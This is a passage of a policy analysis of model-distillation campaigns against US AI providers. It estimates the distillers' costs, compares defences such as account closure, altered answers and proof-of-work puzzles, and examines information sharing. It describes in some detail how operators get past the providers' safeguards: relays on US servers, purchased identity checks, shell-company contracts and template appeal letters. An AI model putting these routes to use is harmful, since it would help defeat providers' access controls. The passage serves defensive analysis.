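| 0.5 | 900,000 | 520,000 | 42% | 1.72 million |
| 0.1 | 820,000 | 136,000 | 83% | 7.8 million |
| 0 | 800,000 | 40,000 | 95% | No number is enough |

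If the fifth model is equally good, the other four providers have only sent it more business. If its answers are half as useful, the laboratory can compensate by buying more of them, which at the baseline price of 4.8 cents would raise its daily bill from $48,000 to about $84,000. A large company could easily afford that. If the answers are a tenth as useful, the bill would be nearly eight times the original.

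For a problem like the water tank, many models would be adequate substitutes. Lambert found that a weaker model is sometimes a better teacher, which makes the fifth provider an even bigger problem. But some skills can be learned well from only a few models. Anthropic says the February campaigns all targeted Claude's most distinctive capabilities, which it lists as agentic reasoning, tool use and coding. If only two providers have a model good enough at a particular skill, those two can protect it without the other three.

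The substitute doesn't have to be American, either. The Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology argues, in an analysis cited by Just Security, that Chinese laboratories pick up extracted capabilities from each other's open-weight models and published techniques. If so, American providers would have to stop the first laboratory that extracts a capability, because they can't control what the others learn from it.

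Sharing account records also can't stop the sale of saved exchanges. Martindale (2026) calls such sales an "elusive vector" in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

### Who profits from volume

At list price, the fifth provider would earn about $36,000 a day, or $1.1 million a month, from the redirected exchanges, which gives it a reason not to investigate them closely. It has more reason to cooperate if the requests come through shared subscriptions, because a relay that gets $2,000 of usage from a $200 plan may cost the provider more than it pays.

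Aggregators earn more as their customers use more. Assuming a 5 per cent commission, an aggregator would earn $38,400 from the baseline campaign of $768,000. But if it sells $100 million of the same provider's models a year, it would lose $5 million in annual commission if the provider ended the contract. The provider can use the threat of ending the contract to require identity checks and a stable code for each customer. The code lets the provider cut off one suspicious customer without cutting off the aggregator's others.

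A provider has less power over a large cloud company, which may be both its supplier of computing power and one of its owners. Cloud companies also worry about the cost of checking customers. Just Security reports that industry groups have objected to the burden DAAMTA could place on them, and considers the concern legitimate. A cloud company would more easily accept a narrow request about one account than a duty to investigate who owns every customer.

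Universities and start-up programmes should be easier to persuade. Anthropic says fraudsters most often exploited its educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up accounts. A university can quickly confirm whether someone is a student, and it has a reason to help because fraud could end its discount.

Chinese sales platforms have the opposite interest. A House committee found Taobao sellers openly offering access to Claude, with top listings showing 50,000 transactions and 7,000 repeat purchases, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. Alibaba owns Taobao, and the committee also named Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent among the major customers of relay operators. Taobao is therefore unlikely to remove the listings voluntarily.

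### The Forum, the memo and the advisory

American providers can already share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. The Forum lists information sharing as one of its three core mandates. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using it to exchange information about distillation (*OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, republished by Hindustan Times). OpenAI confirmed its part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. The report doesn't mention xAI, although the agencies say Chinese companies also distilled its Grok models.

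President Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025 called for an information sharing and analysis centre, partly to deal with distillation. Banks have had one since 1999. Such a centre would suit clouds, hosts and carriers better than a forum that AI developers set up for themselves.

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, signed National Science and Technology Memorandum 4, or NSTM-4. It commits the administration to tell American AI companies which foreign actors are distilling their models and how, to help the companies coordinate, and to develop best practices with them. The administration also promises to "explore a range of measures" to hold the foreign actors accountable. ASIS International asked the White House for more detail about its work with the private sector and received no reply.

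The September advisory shared some of this information by naming six companies and describing their methods. According to MeriTalk, one of the advisory's three recommendations is to expand intelligence sharing across providers, clouds and aggregators. SecureWorld points out that the advisory doesn't say who should organise this sharing or what legal protection the companies would have. SecureWorld slightly overstates its case in saying that competing laboratories have no established mechanism, since the Forum was already in use. But the Forum doesn't give an aggregator or a small hosting company an obvious way to take part.

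The government has done less about accountability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on 23 July that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation, The Straits Times reports. By mid-October, the government had put no company on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

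Private companies have been sharing information without waiting for a new body to be set up. Team Cymru gave the affected providers its list of relay addresses, and Anthropic says it has sent technical indicators to other laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities.

### Has sharing produced results?

The clearest benefit of sharing so far is better attribution. Reports from other companies helped Anthropic identify some of the laboratories in February, though Anthropic didn't say how many accounts those reports helped it find.

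In an earlier, less encouraging case, Microsoft and OpenAI, which are close partners, had evidence of data extraction but couldn't end it. Just Security reports that in 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. The two companies investigated after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. More than a year later, OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek was still extracting results, with increasingly sophisticated methods.

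Sharing didn't prevent the largest known campaign either. Alibaba began that campaign, which Anthropic reported in June, on 22 April, the day before Kratsios signed NSTM-4. Information sharing through the Forum was still limited then, so the case is weak evidence of how well a faster exchange would work.

There is some evidence that defences have slowed Chinese laboratories since then. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that efforts against distillation probably take effect sooner than limits on computing, because they interfere with the later training behind intermediate releases. Zhipu still released one such model, GLM-5.4, in late November while its flagship was delayed, according to The Business Times.

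Defences that a provider can adopt by itself may deserve the credit. Zhou describes two that Anthropic introduced in October, which stop customers from editing a conversation's history and isolate Anthropic's models from one another. No published figures separate the effect of these defences from that of sharing.

A better example of joint action comes from outside AI. Google used research from Spur and Lumen to disrupt the IPIDEA proxy network, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Light Is Blinking Red* (2026). Spur and Lumen could study the network from outside, while Google could act against the apps on Android phones. The network's 40 per cent loss suggests that sharing works best when the information goes to someone who can act on it.

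### Singapore and other places where relays operate

The advisory also calls for sharing information with allied nations. On 24 April, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn foreign governments about distillation by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing. No foreign government is publicly known to have closed a relay or handed over ownership records as a result.

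Singapore's help could be especially useful because Chinese companies have subsidiaries there. Its law-enforcement agencies can search a register of the people who control companies, which is closed to the public. Those searches could help identify the owner of a front company that looks like an ordinary business to Anthropic. Singapore's hosting companies could also check who rents relay servers.

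A foreign police force normally needs evidence of a crime under its own law. Breaking Anthropic's terms may not be a crime there, so a request would have a better chance if it led with evidence of stolen cards or forged identity documents. Formal requests between governments often take months, which is too slow for a pool of disposable accounts but could work against a front company that took months to establish.

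The US government has put more pressure on the same region over chips. Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* describes a November rule that added licensing requirements for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation told the newspaper that the four Asian countries had been major hubs for computing power rented by Chinese laboratories or bound for China. He said Brazil has looser rules on disclosing who runs a business, which could make it attractive to front companies too.

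The United States can apply this pressure because large data centres need many American chips. A relay needs only a small rented server, so Washington can't control it through chip licences. Even customers who need the chips can move elsewhere, and Moonshot has stepped up its efforts to rent computing power in Europe, according to The Business Times. A relay operator could move there in an afternoon.

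A government in South-East Asia might reasonably be unwilling to annoy Beijing to protect American companies' sales. It would have a stronger reason to help if the evidence showed that relays were using its citizens' stolen cards, or that proxy companies were renting out citizens' home internet connections without their knowledge.

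## Testing whether the distiller's costs have risen

A provider can close millions of accounts without making distillation much more expensive. To find out whether a control has worked, the provider has to estimate what a distiller now pays for each usable answer and how long the distiller takes to collect enough of them.

### The baseline with shorter-lived accounts

The campaigns that Anthropic described in February averaged about 667 exchanges per account. The table shows what the accounts would cost if the provider closed them sooner, assuming a false identity costs either $30, as before, or $10.

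| Exchanges before closure | Accounts for 16 million exchanges | Cost at $30 | Cost at $10 | Accounts for 150,000 exchanges | Cost at $30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 667 | 24,000 | $720,000 | $240,000 | 225 | $6,750 |
| 50 | 320,000 | $9.6 million | $3.2 million | 3,000 | $90,000 |
| 1 | 16 million | $480 million | $160 million | 150,000 | $4.5 million |

The lower price is closer to what sellers now charge. Cheng, in *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*, reports that in November 2026 help with Claude's identity check started at 65 yuan (about $10), and that one shop charged $20. The Indonesians who did this work earned $1 to $2 a job. Some of these accounts fail, and one seller, who offered no refund, warned that an account could be banned immediately after it passed the check. If half the $10 accounts were banned this way, each working one would cost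 $20.

If each identity costs $30, closing accounts after 50 exchanges raises the distiller's combined bill for tokens and accounts from about $1.5 million to $10.4 million. Doubling the price of residential proxies would add about $1,000. Network evidence is therefore far more useful for recognising accounts early than for making connections expensive.

The $480 million bill is only a theoretical limit, because to close every account after one exchange, a provider would have to recognise distillers before they had done anything unusual. Even closing accounts after 50 exchanges would be hard. In Khilar's model, with the figures used earlier, an account scores only 0.35 after 50 exchanges, and the provider investigates at 6. To reach that score, it would have to pool the evidence from 288 such accounts. It could then quickly close new accounts that shared a card, server or prompt template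 with the ones it already knew.

The distiller may run out of accounts or time before it runs out of money. If it can open g accounts a day and each lasts for k exchanges, then

exchanges collected per day = g·k

Suppose the distiller can open 1,000 accounts a day. At 667 exchanges per account, it collects 16 million exchanges in 24 days. At 50 per account, it needs 320 days, and at one per account, almost 44 years. If each month of delay costs the distiller $10 million, the hypothetical figure used earlier, the extra 296 days cost nearly $100 million, about ten times as much as the accounts.

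Recruiting enough people could be difficult too. An Indonesian student told Cheng that she had brought in about 20 people. If each person opened one account, a distiller would need 16,000 recruiters as successful as she was to get 320,000 accounts.

None of this applies if an account needs only a phone check. At 26 cents each, 320,000 accounts cost about $83,000. *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026), a Chinese history of Claude bans, reports that Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. At that rate, 320,000 accounts are roughly five days' bans. Many of the banned accounts had nothing to do with distillation, but with so many banned, accounts are probably easy to open when nobody checks who is opening them.

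The same controls do much less against a collection of 150,000 exchanges, the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. Closing accounts after 50 exchanges costs the distiller as much per exchange as in the larger campaign, but it adds only about $83,000 in total, which a large laboratory would hardly notice. At 1,000 new accounts a day, the distiller finishes in three days.

### Why leakage rates don't simply multiply

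A provider with several controls might be tempted to multiply their leakage rates. Suppose geoblocking lets through 1 per cent of direct requests from China, proxy detection misses 14 per cent of proxies, and account review misses 20 per cent of distillers. Multiplied together, these give

0.01 × 0.14 × 0.20 = 0.00028

or 0.028 per cent. Out of 16 million attempts, only 4,480 would succeed.

But a request through a relay in Virginia comes from a permitted address and shows no proxy's time gap. It passes the first two controls every time, so its leakage is

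1 × 1 × 0.20 = 0.20

and 3.2 million attempts succeed. The provider has to calculate leakage separately for each route and weight it by the share of requests that use the route:

total leakage = r₁·ℓ₁ + r₂·ℓ₂ + …

where r is a route's share of the attempts and ℓ is the leakage along the whole route. If only a tenth of the attempts went through the relay, total leakage would still be about 2 per cent, over 70 times the figure from simple multiplication. A distiller that learns which route works will soon send everything that way.

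Multiplying leakage rates can also give the wrong result on a single route, because the accounts that pass one control may be the ones most likely to pass the next. Suppose 20 of 100 fraudulent accounts belong to a careful operator, and two controls each miss those 20 and catch the rest. Their combined leakage is 20 per cent, but multiplying the two rates would give 4 per cent.

Anthropic found a route of this kind in May 2026, when it investigated a platform that gave life-science researchers in unsupported countries access to Claude. The platform avoided the regional block by sending its traffic through American servers. It also used a service with zero data retention, which didn't keep the prompts, so there was little to review later.

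Business contracts can avoid even more controls. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* describes resellers that set up shell companies in South-East Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign enterprise agreements with Anthropic or Amazon's cloud. A shell company has a permitted address, a reason to use Claude heavily and no need for thousands of phone numbers. (The account is third-hand. DT Next takes it from a South Korean newspaper that drew on The Information.)

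A provider can measure leakage by having its own testers try complete routes, from a connection in China to a saved answer. Testing each control separately would miss routes that avoid several controls at once.

### Did relay prices rise after the restrictions?

If restrictions made Claude accounts scarce, relays would probably charge more. Anthropic introduced its ownership rule in September 2025 and began asking some users for identification in April 2026. In May, Qian found relays still selling Claude tokens at 70 to 90 per cent below the official price. In June, the Vectoral investigation that skybrian-links quoted found median discounts of 94 to 98 per cent at the ten cheapest of 49 relays.

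These prices show that access stayed cheap after both restrictions, but not whether it would have been cheaper still without them, because neither source followed the same relays before and after. The three relays that the CISPA researchers tested in late 2025 mostly charged between 0.6 and 1.1 times the official price, but for other companies' models. The three sets of figures therefore can't be combined to show that prices fell.

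Recruits' pay is another clue to whether costs have risen. Cheng found a December 2024 advertisement offering Indonesians 30,000 rupiah to verify an account at a cryptocurrency exchange. In November 2026, the student's recruits earned the same amount for a Claude account. Some brokers used the same people for both kinds of work. Identity checks created a new cost for relays, but they don't seem to have made it harder to find willing people.

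A provider could measure the effect of a new control by recording the prices of Claude and a rival's model at the same relays for several weeks before and after introducing it. If Claude's price rose from 10 to 15 cents per dollar of usage while the rival's rose from 10 to 12, the control may have added about 3 cents. The comparison would exclude changes that affect all models, such as a rise in payment fees.

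It wouldn't rule out changes in demand for Claude itself. Xiaopai Liu, who runs an AI image company, told Cheng that he usually needs six or seven Claude Max accounts and has lost nearly 20 to bans. After Google released Gemini 4 Neon in November, he added three Gemini accounts and said he might spend the money for his next Claude account on Gemini. If many customers did the same, Claude's price at relays could fall even as accounts became harder to get.

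Uptime, the share of time a relay is working, has a similar weakness. Qian says public lists rank relays by current price and uptime, which makes both easy to collect. But a relay that has lost its Claude accounts can keep answering by supplying another model. The lists may also drop relays that close, so the average uptime of those still listed can rise while the market gets worse.

### What test purchases can add

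A provider can check what relays supply by buying access from them, sending a harmless prompt with a unique phrase, and searching its own records for that phrase. If the phrase appears, the provider knows which account the relay used and can measure how long the account lasts. If it doesn't, the relay supplied a different model or bought access through a company that doesn't share its records.

Failed purchases also add to the distiller's costs. Macheng Shen, an independent AI researcher, paid a reseller 1,250 yuan (about $190) for a Claude Max account and never managed to sign in. The seller offered a refund after he complained publicly, but he had not received it when Cheng wrote about him. If one purchase in five failed without a refund, each working account would cost about $238 on average.

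A test buyer may still pay more than a laboratory. One broker told Cheng that he negotiates a rate for bulk orders and charges individuals more because they take more of his time. Sellers might also recognise a tester and supply their best accounts. Each purchase also funds the business the provider wants to close, possibly for an account opened with a villager's identity document.

### Why fewer detected accounts may be bad news

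Account lifetime is the most useful thing to measure, but an average or median can hide the accounts that collect most of the answers. Suppose a provider closes nine accounts after 50 exchanges each and misses a tenth account that makes 10,000. The median lifetime is 50, which looks like a success, but the tenth account collected 96 per cent of the answers. The provider should therefore count how many exchanges came from accounts that lasted longer than its target.

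Anthropic also can't measure the lifetime of accounts it never finds, so bans within two hours show its speed only in the cases it caught. 袁 describes a user in China who made no effort to hide. His computer was set to Shanghai time and Claude's memory recorded that he was in mainland China, yet all three of his accounts still worked. He wasn't a distiller, but his accounts would be missing from any average based on bans. Cheng found no data from sellers on how long rented accounts usually stay active.

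The number of bans can mislead in either direction. Anthropic's total for the first half of 2026 was almost eight times that of the previous six months, which could be because it caught a larger share of abusive accounts or because people opened more of them. Counts of campaigns have the same problem. Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories in February, and by September it had disrupted attacks from seven, according to the Reuters report published by ThePrint.

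A fall in the number of detected accounts is just as ambiguous. If a relay replaced 3,000 small accounts with one enterprise contract held by a shell company, the provider would detect 2,999 fewer accounts even if it found the shell company. If it missed the company, the count would fall to zero while collection continued at the same rate.

According to 袁, Anthropic's share-sale prospectus says that 5 to 7 per cent of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to have broken its policies or commercial terms. 袁 puts that at $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion, on revenue of about $33 billion. The figure covers every kind of violation but leaves out customers Anthropic hasn't caught. It would fall if Anthropic stopped violators sooner, but also if it found fewer of them.

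The time an operator takes to replace lost access is harder to disguise. When Anthropic banned the life-science platform's accounts and worked with partners to take down its relays, the operator regained access within days. Within weeks, it was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. The provider should measure the time until an operator recovers its previous volume, because the first new account may restore only a small part of it. Even then, the provider could mistake an operator that had moved to another provider for one that had given up.

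### Counting the customers blocked by mistake

Between January and June 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed its decision in 42,000 cases. That is 10.6 per cent of appeals, or less than 0.4 per cent of all banned accounts. The second figure may understate Anthropic's mistakes, because many people don't appeal. Some of the people 袁 describes waited months for a reply, while one person got an account back after writing only that he used it for coding.

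A successful appeal doesn't prove that a customer was honest, either. In August 2024, a user of a Chinese forum posted a template appeal letter in which the sender claims to be an American who had to use a proxy on a business trip to China. Another user recovered an old account with a letter based on it.

An independent reviewer could examine a random sample of banned accounts, including those whose owners never appealed. If 30 out of 1,000 belonged to honest customers, the provider could estimate that 3 per cent of its bans were wrong. The reviewer would still have to make judgements about accounts with little history, but the estimate wouldn't depend on which owners chose to appeal.

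### Altering the answers

A provider can make its answers less useful for training, rather than harder to get. *DistillGuard* tested nine ways to do this with a 14-billion-parameter teacher and a 7-billion-parameter student, both from the Qwen family. The student learned from 10,000 answers on mathematics, programming and general tasks. The table gives some of *DistillGuard*'s results.

| Change to the answers | Student's maths score | Student's coding score | Fall in the teacher's own maths score |
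|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | – |
| Heaviest paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 93.9% | 24% |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 13% |
| Working removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 84% |

The last column shows the loss to an honest customer. Giving wrong answers to nearly a third of prompts seriously harmed customers with maths problems but barely harmed the student. Removing the working was the only measure that made the student much worse at mathematics. No measure protected the teacher's programming skills, which were among the main targets of the campaigns against Claude.

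Even the one success is doubtful. Removing the working reduced the teacher's maths score from 78.4 to 12.6 per cent, but if the teacher had already solved the water-tank problem, deleting its explanation should still have left the answer, 48 minutes. The program that removed the working may have garbled or discarded many of the answers. If so, the student learned partly from bad data, and the experiment overstates both how much removing the working hinders the student and how much it lowers the teacher's score.

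*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) introduced a subtler method. As the teacher writes, a second, smaller model stands in for the distiller's student, and a program estimates which next tokens would make that student worse at a chosen task. In simplified form, it gives each possible token the score

log p + λ·Δ

where p is the teacher's normal probability for the token, Δ is the estimated harm to the student and λ sets the strength. The teacher then favours tokens that are still plausible but make poor training material.

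In the tests in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, this lowered the student's accuracy by about 40 per cent when it lowered the teacher's by about 20 per cent. Accuracy alone understates the harm to customers. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that the altered reasoning sometimes switched to another language partway through an answer to an English question. It proposes training the teacher with a small add-on instead, which avoids running a second model for every answer.

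*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result from having a language model rewrite the teacher's reasoning to make it less useful for training. In its tests, the rewriting had a strong effect on the student, with no loss of teacher performance and sometimes a gain. *DistillGuard* asked for different wording, not for text that would spoil the training, so its finding on paraphrasing only seems to contradict this one.

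Further training may undo such damage. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, note that the earlier studies they know of tested the student immediately after distillation. A real laboratory would probably continue training it with reinforcement learning. The researchers trained small students on answers altered by antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which cut the teacher's score by 10, 30 and 86 per cent.

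After reinforcement learning, the students trained on the two milder versions performed almost as well as one trained on unaltered answers and better than one that had skipped distillation, so the altered answers had still helped. Only the strongest version did lasting damage, but it also cut the teacher's score by 86 per cent, which makes the teacher useless to customers. Javaheri and colleagues doubt that a provider would accept even the 10 per cent loss.

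The student models had at most 3 billion parameters and were trained only on mathematics, so the results may not hold for a large model that writes software. The argument is still persuasive because reinforcement learning can start with a model that succeeds only occasionally.

### Does hiding the reasoning help?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already return a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. Javaheri and colleagues tested this protection on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For Claude and GPT, the summaries and final answers contained enough information for a student to end up, after reinforcement learning, about as capable as one trained on the full reasoning. The researchers couldn't make this comparison for Gemini because they couldn't obtain its full reasoning.

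This is a reason to be cautious about Anthropic's October claim that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. If the remaining text is nearly as useful, a 99 per cent fall in reasoning tokens could reduce what the student model learns by much less. Zhipu's delayed model is some evidence that the new defences still hinder distillers, perhaps because they also include closing accounts and charging for blocked requests.

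Javaheri and colleagues expect more from defences that judge related requests together. They also support refusing whole subjects in some cases. Claude Fable 5's refusal to answer cybersecurity questions reportedly defeated one laboratory's attempt to distil its cybersecurity skills, and most customers lose little from the refusal.

Judging requests in batches depends on linking accounts, where network evidence and altered answers can reinforce each other. If a provider with 10 million customers altered answers only for suspected distillers and wrongly suspected 0.2 per cent of its customers, about 20,000 would lose accuracy, rather than all 10 million if it altered everyone's answers.

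Altered answers also add more to the distiller's costs when accounts are short-lived. The cost of each usable answer is

(token cost + account cost per exchange) / u

where u is the share of answers that the distiller can use. With a $30 identity and 667 exchanges per account, an exchange costs 9.3 cents. If the provider makes half the answers useless, the distiller pays another 9.3 cents for each good one. With only 50 exchanges per account, an exchange costs 64.8 cents, and the same change adds 64.8 cents, or seven times as much.

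Help Net Security reports that the agencies also suggest differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to a model's output, but warn that stronger protection can make the model less accurate. *DistillGuard* calls the noise required for text impractically large.

### Puzzles for every request

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic et al., 2022) proposes making suspicious users do more computation to get answers, without changing the answers themselves. Before a user can read an answer, their computer must solve a puzzle by trying numbers until one produces a code that starts with enough binary zeros. Each additional zero required doubles the expected number of attempts. The provider estimates how much information about the model each account has gained, and gives harder puzzles to accounts that have gained more than expected.

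Computing time is too cheap for puzzles to work well against a laboratory. Suppose each exchange requires a puzzle that takes one minute on a processor core costing 4 cents an hour. The puzzles for a campaign of 16 million exchanges would then take about 267,000 core-hours and cost under $11,000. A $30 identity adds 60 cents per exchange if its account lasts for 50 exchanges. A puzzle would have to take 15 hours to add as much.

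Choosing whom to burden is also difficult. The method was designed for models with narrower tasks, such as sorting images into categories, where a provider can predict what honest users will ask. *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (2022) found this much harder for models that people adapt to many tasks, because almost any request might be legitimate. A general model like Claude has the same problem. A distiller could also spread its requests over many accounts so that each gets an easy puzzle.

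### How chip controls compare

Chip controls raise the distiller's cost of training a student model on the answers it collects, but not the price of the answers themselves. Uren considers the controls the most effective tool the United States has, and criticised the White House for leaving them out of its April memo on distillation.

His main evidence is DeepSeek's V4 model, which was significantly delayed after the company tried and failed to train it on Huawei chips. DeepSeek eventually used Nvidia chips, which it could get partly because enforcement had gaps. A Chinese technology blogger also blamed limited computing power and money for V4 handling only text. This is better evidence of delay than any published for address blocking, but it comes from one company and concerns all of its training, whether or not it used distilled data.

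Chip controls could make altered answers more effective. In Javaheri and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning repaired the damage from altered answers, and they describe it as the most computing-intensive part of a model's later training. A laboratory with few chips can do less of that repair, though it may also have reason to pay more for a teacher's answers. Anthropic doesn't mention that incentive when it argues that restricting chips also limits the scale of distillation.

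The two kinds of control now overlap, which makes their effects hard to separate. The US rule on overseas data centres took effect on 19 November 2026, about five weeks after Anthropic announced its new defences. If a Chinese laboratory releases its next model late, either the rule or the defences could be the cause. Relay prices alone won't identify which, because they could rise if accounts became scarcer or if laboratories that had lost their chips started buying more answers.
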